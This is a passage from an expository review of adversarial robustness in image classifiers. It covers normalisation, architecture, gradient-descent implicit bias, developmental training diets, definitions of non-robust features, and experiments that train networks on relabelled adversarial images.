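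Benz and colleagues propose instead that normalisation helps a network learn non-robust features, meaning patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They trained a ResNet-18 on images in which only such patterns predicted the labels. With batch norm, the network began to learn after about 25 passes through the data. Without it, accuracy stayed at 10%, which is chance. This alone is weak evidence, because little can be inferred about what a network would have learned if it fails to train. A second experiment, using images whose robust features pointed to one class and whose non-robust features pointed to another, is more convincing. The network with batch norm first followed the robust features, reaching about 80% agreement with them, then gradually switched to the non-robust ones and lost most of what it had learned first. The network without batch norm followed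 the robust features throughout.

If this is right, a design choice affects vulnerability by changing which patterns in the images the network learns. It would also explain why batch norm made no difference to robust accuracy in their experiments with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, since that training may already discard the patterns that batch norm helps the network learn.

Batch norm also complicates the finding that more pixels make a network easier to attack. Galloway and colleagues note that Simon-Gabriel's group used batch norm in its experiments. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 84 pixels per side and trained a small fully connected network at each size. Under the same attack, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 47.6% without batch norm and from 22.9% to 6.1% with it. Removing batch norm therefore did not stop the decline, but adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did. The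 network without batch norm then scored 87.9% at both 56 and 84 pixels per side, and the one with it scored 66.2% and 65.1%. Vulnerability grew with image size because the weights were unpenalised, and batch norm separately lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

### Transformers, width and depth

Vision transformers are the main alternative to convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides the same small filters over the whole picture, while a transformer cuts the picture into patches and combines information from any patch with any other. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) found that the two were about equally robust to adversarial attacks when they were matched in size and the convolutional network was trained with the transformer's recipe. Earlier comparisons had found transformers much more robust, but these were unfair because the models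 differed in size and training method. The transformer still did better on unusual kinds of images that nobody had altered to fool it, apparently because of its architecture.

Smaller design changes matter even less, at least by one measure. Benz and colleagues compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly noisy copy of it. The two gradients point in more similar directions in robust networks than in fragile ones. Changing the width, depth, type of ReLU, optimiser or weight decay had only a slight effect on this similarity. Normalisation was the only factor they tested that had a large effect. However, the measure is a proxy for robustness, and the weight-decay result is hard to reconcile with the large gains from weight decay on enlarged digits.

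### Front ends modelled on biology

Since people do not misread the altered panda, Dapello and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, put a model of the first visual area of the primate cortex in front of ordinary networks. The model had fixed filters and random noise in its responses. Networks with this front end resisted small perturbations better than the same networks without it.

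The retina comes earlier still. Its light-sensitive cells have direct electrical connections to their neighbours, called gap junctions, which smooth out noise. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, turned each pixel of an image into a simulated cell with voltage V and let current flow between neighbours:

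$$c_m\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_L(V_i-E_L)+\sum_j g_{gap}(V_j-V_i)+I_i^{photo}$$

The first term is leakage, the second pulls each cell towards its neighbours, and the third is the light input. After 300 simulated milliseconds, each cell's peak voltage becomes a pixel of a new, smoother image, which goes to the network. The filter has no trained parameters.

On greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, three networks with this filter kept between 44% and 68% accuracy under a 30-step attack with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). Two older image-cleaning methods gave about 10%. With random black and white specks added to the training images, two of the three filtered networks reached 83% and 85%. These last two scores are suspiciously high. They are well above the best RobustBench score for colour CIFAR-10 pictures at about the same budget, even allowing for RobustBench's stronger attacks.

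The gain in robustness came from how Yue and colleagues computed the attack. They calculated each perturbation on the network alone, then passed the perturbed image through the filter, so the attack did not account for the defence. They later rewrote the filter as a 600-layer recurrent network so that gradients could flow through it, and attacked again. This attack succeeded, and the gain disappeared. They acknowledge that the gap junctions probably mask the true gradient.

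They add that the brain may benefit from this, since the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. It is hard to see how that would help, because an attacker calculates a perturbation on a copy or model of the system and doesn't need to send signals backwards through the eye itself. If the perturbation exists, it will work on the original. At most, the missing feedback makes it harder to find. So this experiment gives no reason to think that gap junctions account for human robustness.

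### Why gradient descent ends at fragile networks

Adversarial training shows that changing the training objective can make a network more robust, but it doesn't explain why the ordinary objective produces a fragile one. A series of proofs since 2022 explains this for small networks trained on highly idealized data.

A large network can usually label its training images correctly with many different settings of its weights, and the loss hardly distinguishes between them. Gradient descent nevertheless ends up at only some of these settings, a tendency called its implicit bias. For two-layer ReLU networks with a standard loss, theorists had already worked out what the bias is. They treated training as a continuous process with infinitely small steps, called gradient flow. Once every training example has the right label, the weights keep growing, but their direction settles at a stationary point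 of this problem:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

Here N is the network's output and each label y is +1 or −1. The solution has the smallest weights for which N has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1 on every training example. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution but is not necessarily the best one.

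Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example simple enough to check by hand. There are 100 training examples, and each input is a list of 100 numbers. Example i has a 10 in position i and zeros everywhere else. The first 50 examples are labeled +1 and the other 50 are labeled −1. Any two inputs are about 14 apart, which leaves plenty of room for a robust classifier.

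Two networks have the same layout, with 100 hidden ReLU units, one for each example. Each network adds the outputs of the units for the +1 examples and subtracts the outputs of the units for the −1 examples.

1. In the robust network, each unit multiplies the number in its own position by 0.2 and subtracts 1. For its own example it gives 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. For any other example it gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Every example gets the right label, with a score of exactly 1.
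2. To change this network's answer, an attacker has to switch off the active unit or switch on another. Either takes a change of 5 in a single position, so no perturbation shorter than 5 can work.
3. In the fragile network, each unit multiplies its number by 0.1 and subtracts nothing. For its own example it gives 1, and for any other exactly 0. Again every label is right, with a score of exactly 1.
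4. But every idle unit is now at its threshold, and the smallest increase gets through. Take a +1 example and add 0.4 to each of the 50 positions that belong to −1 examples. Each of those units contributes 0.04, and together they subtract 2, so the output goes from +1 to −1. The perturbation has a length of 0.4 × √50, or about 2.8.

The difference in robustness between the two networks grows with the input dimension. With 10,000 numbers per input, the robust network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50, while one of length 2.8 can change the fragile network's classification. The fragile network has smaller weights and no offsets, so it is the better solution to the minimisation problem that describes where gradient flow goes. This is surprising because in a linear classifier, smaller weights mean a wider gap between the classes and more robustness.

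The theorem covers every stationary point when the m training examples have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. If neither label is rare, a single perturbation with a length of order √(d/m) changes the network's classification of every training example when added to the examples with one label and subtracted from those with the other. But a robust network for the same data withstands perturbations of order √d. The result holds for any network width and any initial weights. The perturbation is a multiple of Σyᵢxᵢ, the sum of the +1 examples minus the sum of the −1 examples, so an attacker can calculate it from the training set without seeing the network. It therefore transfers between all the networks that this training could produce from those data. The theorems about random weights could not explain this transfer.

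This fragility comes from the training procedure, which selects the fragile weights. The two networks in the example have the same units in the same arrangement and differ only in their weights, so the architecture is not the cause. A robust network also labels the same examples just as well, which rules out the data.

Vardi and colleagues prove this only for the training examples, and only when there are fewer examples than dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new examples and much larger training sets by assuming that the data fall into k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. Trained networks of any width label new examples correctly, but a single perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the labels they give to almost all these examples. A network exists that withstands perturbations of size √d/8. When the clusters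 are tight, a much simpler solution is to give each new example the label of its nearest training example. This rule is equally accurate, and fooling it takes a perturbation of order √d.

In this setting, the perturbation points along the sum of the +1 centres minus the sum of the −1 centres. Frei and colleagues show that how far an example lies along this direction predicts its label almost perfectly, so the direction is a real pattern in the data, but a short step can reverse it. The individual cluster centres are also real patterns, and changing an example to resemble a different centre takes a long step. A network could use the centres separately, but gradient flow leads to one that is sensitive to all of them at once.

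Two networks can evidently share a weakness just because they memorised the same examples. Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments with random inputs and coin-flip labels, so nothing in the training set could predict the label of a new example. A single small perturbation, computed from the training examples, still changed the network's label for at least 92% of them. Shared memorisation could not explain transfer between networks trained on separate sets of images, which Szegedy's group observed in 2013.

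Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that gradient descent on clustered data brings each hidden unit close to an average of the cluster centres for its class, whereas a robust network would have one unit per centre. They then changed only the labels, so that each named a cluster instead of one of two classes. The same kind of network, trained with the same gradient descent, now learned the centres separately, and the two-class classifier built from it was as robust as the data allow. They report that finer labels also improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, without adversarial training.

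Changing a network's design can also make it more robust. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites a proof by Min and Vidal that replacing ReLU with a polynomial version makes gradient flow find robust networks on clustered data.

Their own result shows a limit of such proofs, which describe where training would end if it went on forever. They studied a network with two hidden units and two training examples, at −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves the learned boundary towards it, but the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Even when the implicit bias favours robustness, ordinary training may stop long before it reaches the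 most robust boundary.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to photographs, because photographs are not nearly perpendicular to one another and real networks have many more than two layers. The experiments of Vardi and colleagues went beyond the theorem in some respects. The short perturbation still worked when there were far more examples than dimensions, and widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But they also kept training until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far past the point where an engineer would stop. The proofs establish that gradient descent can cause fragility by itself when data and design would allow robustness, but not that it is the main cause in an ImageNet classifier.

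### Training images that imitate a child's vision

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast, nearly colourless world, and their vision takes years to mature. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether neural networks benefit from a similar start. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and altered the training images to match, with each pass through the data representing one, two or four months of life. The control networks had the same design and task, and trained on the same photographs at full quality throughout. All the tests used sharp images.

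The "diet" has three parts. Blur imitates poor acuity and fades with simulated age. Colour starts as grey and is gradually mixed in. For contrast, the computer splits each picture into coarse and fine wave patterns and deletes every pattern weaker than a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(|t/\lambda|,\,1)}$$

Here t is the simulated age in months, P_max is the strength of the picture's strongest pattern, and C_t is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set how severe the deletion is at birth and how quickly it eases.

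The clearest effect was on whether the networks recognised objects by shape or by texture. Given a picture with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as an airplane covered in elephant skin, adults go by shape about 96% of the time. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, did so 34% of the time. The three versions of the diet raised this to 70%, 83% and 90%. The mildest version also raised clean accuracy slightly, from 63.0% to 65.0%, while the middle one lowered it by 4.3 percentage points. The middle version increased reliance on shape in all nine network designs tested, including two transformers.

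The middle version also did much better than the control under attack. At the highest strength tested, accuracy rose from 17% to 40% against the fast gradient sign method and from 11% to 39% against projected gradient descent. But that strength was only 0.001 of the pixel range, which is about a quarter of one 8-bit step and 31 times smaller than the usual 8/255. A network that mislabels most images at that strength is still very fragile. The three "black-box attacks" in the study are Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise, so they measure resistance to random damage and provide little evidence about adversarial examples. Lu and colleagues also compared the diet with adversarial training, which did well against the gradient-based attacks. The diet did better against noise, with about twice the accuracy under heavy impulse noise, and took less than a quarter of the computing time.

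Two further controls help to locate the cause. The first trained networks with only one part of the diet, and contrast contributed most to both reliance on shape and robustness. Contrast alone gave a shape score of 73%, against 41% for blur alone. This fits the idea that networks learn faint predictive patterns, since the contrast step removes the faintest ones. The second control shuffled the ages, so that a network saw the same mixture of degraded images in random order. Reliance on shape was lower than with the natural order. This comparison was reported only for shape, however, so the gain in adversarial robustness could come from seeing degraded images in any order.

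### When one factor changes the effect of another

Each of these experiments measures the effect of a change in one particular setup, and the effect can differ in another. Batch norm lowers robust accuracy under standard training but has no effect under adversarial training. On clustered data, finer labels, a different activation function and a nearest-neighbour rule can each restore robustness alone. When fragility requires several conditions at once and disappears if any one is removed, there is no sensible way to attribute a share of it to each condition.

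Most of these comparisons are also less controlled than they look. Galloway and colleagues could not train VGG networks deeper than 13 layers on CIFAR-10 without batch norm, so the effect of removing it from deeper ones can't be fairly measured. Clean accuracy also tends to change when robust accuracy does. Removing batch norm from ResNet-50 raises its CIFAR-10 accuracy by 20 points under attack but lowers it by more than three points on unaltered images. The network may be harder to fool partly because it has learned fewer patterns for an attacker to exploit. Comparing networks with the same clean accuracy would help separate this explanation from others.

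These comparisons are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming one. Transformers and convolutional networks are about equally vulnerable when trained the same way, so the convolutional design is not the cause. High dimension does not make fragility inevitable, because the enlarged digits stopped getting easier to attack once training included weight decay. The proofs show that a fragile network need not come from fragile data, since gradient descent can combine robust patterns in a fragile way. The comparisons cannot show whether ordinary photographs contain predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, which requires experiments that alter the photographs and their labels directly.

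## What a non-robust feature is

A non-robust feature is a predictive pattern in the data that a small perturbation can reverse. The standard definition comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that relying on such features makes networks vulnerable, though they allow for other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still uses their definition but notes that it leaves out adversarial bugs, which are adversarial examples that exploit no such feature.

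### The definitions

Suppose there are two classes, with label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry an animal is or how bright one pixel is. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, so its units don't matter.

A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some }\rho>0$$

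The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label. If the classes are equally common, the average of this product is the ordinary correlation between the feature and the label.

A feature is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation in the allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

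The attacker may choose a different perturbation for each image. A useful, non-robust feature has a correlation clearly above zero on unaltered images but fails the second condition even for γ = 0. Its average correlation under attack is negative, so the feature points to the wrong class more strongly than to the right one.

Because the second condition depends on the budget, a feature can be robust at one budget and non-robust at a larger one.

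A classifier adds up its features with weights and takes the sign of the total:

$$C(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(b+\sum_{f} w_f\, f(x)\Big)$$

In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the last layer before the class scores.

### Why standard training uses fragile features

In the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, a feature's contribution depends only on its correlation with the label on unaltered images. Two features with the same correlation lower the loss equally, even if an attacker can reverse only one of them. The adversarial loss distinguishes them because it evaluates each feature on the perturbed image. Gradient descent can still converge to one accurate solution rather than another, but in the proofs about nearly perpendicular examples and clusters, it converged to the fragile one.

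The blog post *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which shares its title with the paper, makes the point with a story. Aliens who can see only 32 × 32 pictures, which mean nothing to them, gain status by sorting the pictures into ten arbitrary categories. They learn whatever patterns help. When they find a human paper that shows a picture and an adversarial version of it, they cannot understand why people give both the same label, since a pattern they know well is present in only one. Much like the aliens, a classifier starts out with no reason to treat ears or a tail as more natural evidence than anything else.

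### An example with 10,000 weak features

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a case in which the most accurate classifier has to be fragile. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each example also has d weak features, each a random number with variance 1 and a mean of η in the direction of the label.

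Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. One weak feature is almost useless for prediction, because its mean is only 0.03 while its noise has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging all 10,000 features leaves the mean at 0.03 but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign. The weak features' mean moves from 0.03 to −0.03, so their average is right only about 0.1% of the time.

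| Feature used alone | Average of y·f, clean | Average of y·f, attacked | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.84 | 95% | 95% |
| One weak feature | 0.03 | −0.03 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average of 10,000 weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

Combining the strong feature with the weak ones does not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier mislabels a fraction q of clean examples, its accuracy under this attack is at most 19q, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The attack makes the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of a −1 example. If the strong feature is right, the attacked example is then indistinguishable from a clean −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. Clean examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with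 99% accuracy must label at least four in five of them correctly. It therefore mislabels the attacked examples that look the same. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the data distribution.

In this example, a classifier spreads its weights over thousands of inputs because each weak feature carries a little real evidence. The linear account did not explain why the weights would be spread this way. The example also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. Any highly accurate classifier for these data has to combine the weak features, so the same shift fools every one that does.

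Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers of MNIST digits. Standard training put weight even on features weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored features whose correlation was below a threshold. Standard training on only the better-correlated features also produced a robust classifier, and adding the weaker ones raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. They caution that with limited data, some of these brittle features could come from noise. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses artificial data with a similar design, in which many features are weak and non-robust and fewer are strong and robust, and describes this design as an approximation.

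### Two measures of distance

A single feature can also be both accurate and fragile, if the classes differ only slightly in it but vary even less. Ilyas and colleagues study this with two bell-shaped clouds of points, one per class:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu,\Sigma)$$

Here μ is the centre of the +1 class, −μ is the centre of the other, and Σ describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The best classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the directions vary independently, the weight on each is its class mean divided by its variance.

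Suppose there are just two measurements. The first has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second has class means of ±0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The second predicts the class better because its means are three standard deviations from the midpoint, while those of the first are two.

A step of 0.12 in the first measurement is about a quarter of a standard deviation, well within ordinary variation. The same step in the second is six standard deviations, enough to move a typical member of one class to the centre of the other. The natural distance for the data, the Mahalanobis distance, measures steps in standard deviations, but the attacker's budget limits their plain length. This mismatch creates the vulnerability, because the attacker can cover a large Mahalanobis distance with a short step.

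The best classifier here gives the measurements weights of 4 and 150 and is right 99.98% of the time. A perturbation of length 0.09 moves a typical example to the decision boundary. A classifier that used only the first measurement would be right 97.7% of the time, but moving a typical example to its boundary would take a perturbation of length 1.

The first theorem that Ilyas and colleagues prove concerns an attacker who pays a penalty C for the size of the perturbation. If σᵢ² is the variance in direction i, the attack raises the loss by

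$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\left(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma_i^2-1}\right)^2-1\right]$$

For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions, which makes the two distances agree. But the loss measures how well the model fits the points, and the formula does not contain the class means. A direction in which the data vary little therefore raises the loss even if it does not predict the label and the classifier gives it no weight. The theorem measures the mismatch between the two distances, and this mismatch causes wrong labels only in directions that the classifier uses.

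The second theorem describes adversarial training. It leaves the learned means alone and replaces the learned spread with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where I is an equal spread in all directions and 1/λ grows with the budget. This widens narrow directions the most. In the two-measurement example, setting 1/λ to 0.01 reduces the second weight from 150 to 4.9 and the first only from 4 to 3.7. The attacker then needs a length of 0.65, and clean accuracy falls to 98.4%. The direction of the weights also turns towards the line between the class centres, from 85 degrees away to 50. Ilyas and colleagues offer this as a reason why the gradients of robust networks look more like recognisable objects.

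Robustness does not always reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet standard training finds one that is accurate but fragile. In that case, the fragile feature is in the data, but the training objective leads the classifier to use it.

### Does the definition exclude anything?

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because any function of the image counts as a feature, so every data distribution has non-robust features. Given a robust feature, such as a good measure of furriness, one can define a second feature that has the same value on every image in the data and the opposite value on certain pixel grids that never occur. The second feature predicts the label just as well, but an attacker can reverse it by changing an image slightly to match one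 of those grids. Even the black-and-white pictures on which Tanay and Griffin trained a classifier that has no adversarial examples have non-robust features of this kind.

The objection is correct for the definition as written. It has less force if we count only the features that networks learn, which are the ones in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. But then whether a dataset "has" non-robust features depends partly on the network. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) allow for this in their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*, where they say that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features responsible. Adversarial examples are therefore harder to attribute to either the data or the network alone than the paper's title suggests.

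Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a different problem by looking at linear features, f(x) = aᵀx/‖a‖_Σ, where ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of aᵀx. For these, the attacked average has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term is the feature's usefulness. The second is the budget times the feature's non-robustness. Non-robustness is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change aᵀx, divided by the natural spread of aᵀx. For a per-pixel budget, ‖a‖_* is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, the same sum as in the linearity argument.

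Goh calculated the usefulness and robustness of the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. Fine-grained directions were less robust but also less useful, and no direction stood out as both useful and non-robust. However, he could construct such features in two ways. The first, which he called an ensemble, was to add up many non-robust directions, each with the sign that best matches the label, much as Tsipras and colleagues averaged weak features.

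The other was to contaminate a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For example, suppose we add a fifth as much noise to the strong feature from the table. The noise comes from a measurement that is unrelated to the label and has a natural spread of only 0.01. The mixture's correlation with the label is still 0.88, but a shift of 0.06 is six times that spread and lowers the attacked average to −0.35. Under the definition, this mixture is a useful, non-robust feature, even though the part the attacker exploits predicts nothing.

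The two constructions differ in whether the altered image contains real statistical evidence for the wrong class. It does if the attacker reverses an ensemble, but not if the attacker exploits contamination.

Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition permits contaminated features. Their defence, as Engstrom and colleagues explain, is that the experiments establish more than the definition requires. Ilyas's group trained a new network on adversarial images, each labelled with the wrong class that the attack had aimed for, and the network classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs much better than chance. If the attack had changed only useless noise, the only predictive features would have been the robust ones, which would have pointed to the wrong labels. The new network should then have failed. The same reasoning counts against Nakkiran's artificial twins, which would teach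 a new network nothing about ordinary photographs.

This is a good reply to the claim that all non-robust features are contaminated, but a network could have both contaminated and uncontaminated ones. Goh and the original group agree that there is still no definition that separates the two.

### Contamination during training

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved that something like contamination can arise in training. Their artificial images each combine a few patterns, about k at a time, from a long list of d patterns M₁, M₂ and so on. After standard training of a two-layer ReLU network, the weights of a typical unit i have roughly this form, which *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) also sets out:

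$$w_i\approx M_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\ne j}M_{j'}$$

The first term in each unit's weights is one clean pattern. The rest is a small amount of every other pattern, called the "dense mixture". An ordinary image contains few patterns, so it barely activates the mixture, but an attacker can activate it much more strongly by adding a little of every pattern at once. The trained network has nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and keeps most of each unit's weights.

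These mixtures do not fit neatly into either of Goh's categories, because they contaminate a clean feature but are not useless. The label in this model depends on all the patterns together, and gradient descent adds the mixtures because they match the labels on average. A robust network exists for the same data, so the fragility again comes partly from the training method.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stricter test of usefulness. A feature passes only if several learning methods can use it well, including methods that learn from images without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches. A feature's score is its accuracy under the worst of the methods, relative to the accuracy with the full images. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.79 and non-robust ones 0.31. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the scores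 were 0.67 and 0.13.

The original definition is the special case where the only learning method is ordinary training on labels. The stricter test excludes many features, perhaps too many, because a faint pattern can be good evidence for a label and still be of little use to a method that never sees labels. Li and colleagues also extracted the features from networks trained on labels, which favours training on labels over the other methods.

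### Predictive, fragile, imperceptible, meaningless

The formal definition of a non-robust feature requires only that it be predictive and fragile. Descriptions often add that humans cannot understand or perceive it. Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "highly predictive, yet brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call them "highly predictive but imperceptible to humans".

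"Predictive" refers to an average over the data, so a predictive feature can mislead on a particular picture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained (robust) one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures. On 10.0% of the pictures only the standard network was right, and on 4.3% only the robust network was. They attribute the standard network's errors on the second group to fragile features that point to the wrong class. When they filtered out the finest detail, the standard network labelled 31.8% of that group correctly. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because the standard network had originally got every picture in the group wrong, so no change to the pictures could have lowered its score.

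"Fragile" here means sensitive to the worst perturbation within a budget. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fragile feature need not be sensitive to blur or random noise, though in its tests the two kinds of sensitivity usually occurred together. Adversarially trained networks did better than standard ones on corrupted images in four of five medical datasets, scoring 45.8% against 24.9% on PathMNIST. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) defines robustness to corruptions such as fog and blur without reference to a feature's effect on predictions, so under that definition a feature can be fragile without being predictive.

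The pattern that an adversarial perturbation alters may be easy to see. "Imperceptible" describes the perturbation, which the budget keeps small. The group's blog post argues that we should expect people to rely only on robust features, since researchers choose budgets that leave people's answers unchanged. But people can see a pattern without using it to name the object.

A non-robust feature can also be meaningful. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish statistical quirks of a dataset from small parts of things that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained a network on images whose non-robust features matched the labels and whose robust features pointed to other classes, then tested it on images rebuilt to contain only the features a robust network uses. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the network should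 have scored below chance. It scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%. The CIFAR-10 result is marginal, but the ImageNet result is good evidence that some non-robust features belong to patterns people can recognise, even though the perturbations that exploit them look like noise.

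## Training on mislabelled adversarial images

Ilyas and colleagues altered training images to test whether networks learn non-robust features from photographs and whether attacks change those features. They built four new training sets, trained new networks on them with standard training, and tested those networks on ordinary photographs. Two of the sets contain images rebuilt from a network's internal features. The other two contain adversarial images labelled with the attack's target class, so most or all of the labels look wrong to a person.

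They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

### Rebuilding images from a network's features

If non-robust features make networks fragile, standard training should produce a robust network when only robust features predict the labels. Nobody can edit features out of a photograph by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as a filter. Its last layer before the class scores turns an image x into a list of features g(x). For each training image x with label y, the computer:

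1. picks another training image at random, whatever its class;
2. changes that image's pixels step by step until its features are close to those of x;
3. saves the result, x_r, with the label y.

The second step minimises the distance between the two lists of features:

$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

The starting image is random so that it has no connection with y. Any features in it that the robust network ignores will remain in the finished image, but they cannot help to predict y. This assumes that matching the network's features leaves all other features unchanged, which is only approximately true.

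As a control, the group built a "non-robust dataset" in the same way but with a standard network as the filter. Those pictures look more like the random starting image than like x, so their labels already seem wrong. Standard training on the two sets gave very different networks (CIFAR-10, attacks limited by total length):

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
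|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, non-robust control | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Training on the robust dataset raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% with no change to the training method. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps and a different attack loss lowered the score by no more than two points, so weak attacks do not explain the gain. The protection is limited, though, as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports only 2.0% robust accuracy in a repeat of the experiment with a larger perturbation budget of 8/255 per pixel.

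Part of the gap to adversarial training exists because the rebuilt pictures differ from ordinary ones. At a length of 0.25, the network had 77.3% robust accuracy on its training pictures, 62.5% on new pictures rebuilt the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test pictures.

An adversarially trained network shaped every picture in the robust dataset, so the pictures contain some of what that network had learned and are not simply photographs with something removed. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. They got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the adversarially trained one, so the pictures do not merely encode one network's weights. The experiment is good evidence that the training images alone can determine whether standard training produces a fragile or a fairly robust network,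 but weaker evidence about which features of ordinary photographs make networks fragile.

### Relabelling attacked images

The other two sets address that question more directly. Ilyas and colleagues attacked every training photograph x with projected gradient descent, using a standard network, to make the network see a chosen class t:

$$x_{adv}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(x',t)$$

The change to each picture could have a length of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. Spread evenly, a change of either size shifts each colour value by about two of its 255 steps (for ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels). The researchers then gave the altered picture the label t.

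In the random set, the computer picks t at random from all the classes, so about one CIFAR-10 picture in ten keeps its own label, and what a person sees in a picture doesn't help predict its label. In the fixed-class set, t is always the next class on the list, so all the pictures in a class get the same wrong label. Every cat becomes a "deer", every deer a "dog", and trucks, which come last, become "airplanes".

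A new network, starting from random weights, trained only on these pictures and labels. Its test consisted of unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-class set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network trained only on mislabelled adversarial images, such as cats labelled "deer" and deer labelled "dog", still classified far more ordinary photographs correctly than the 10% expected by chance.

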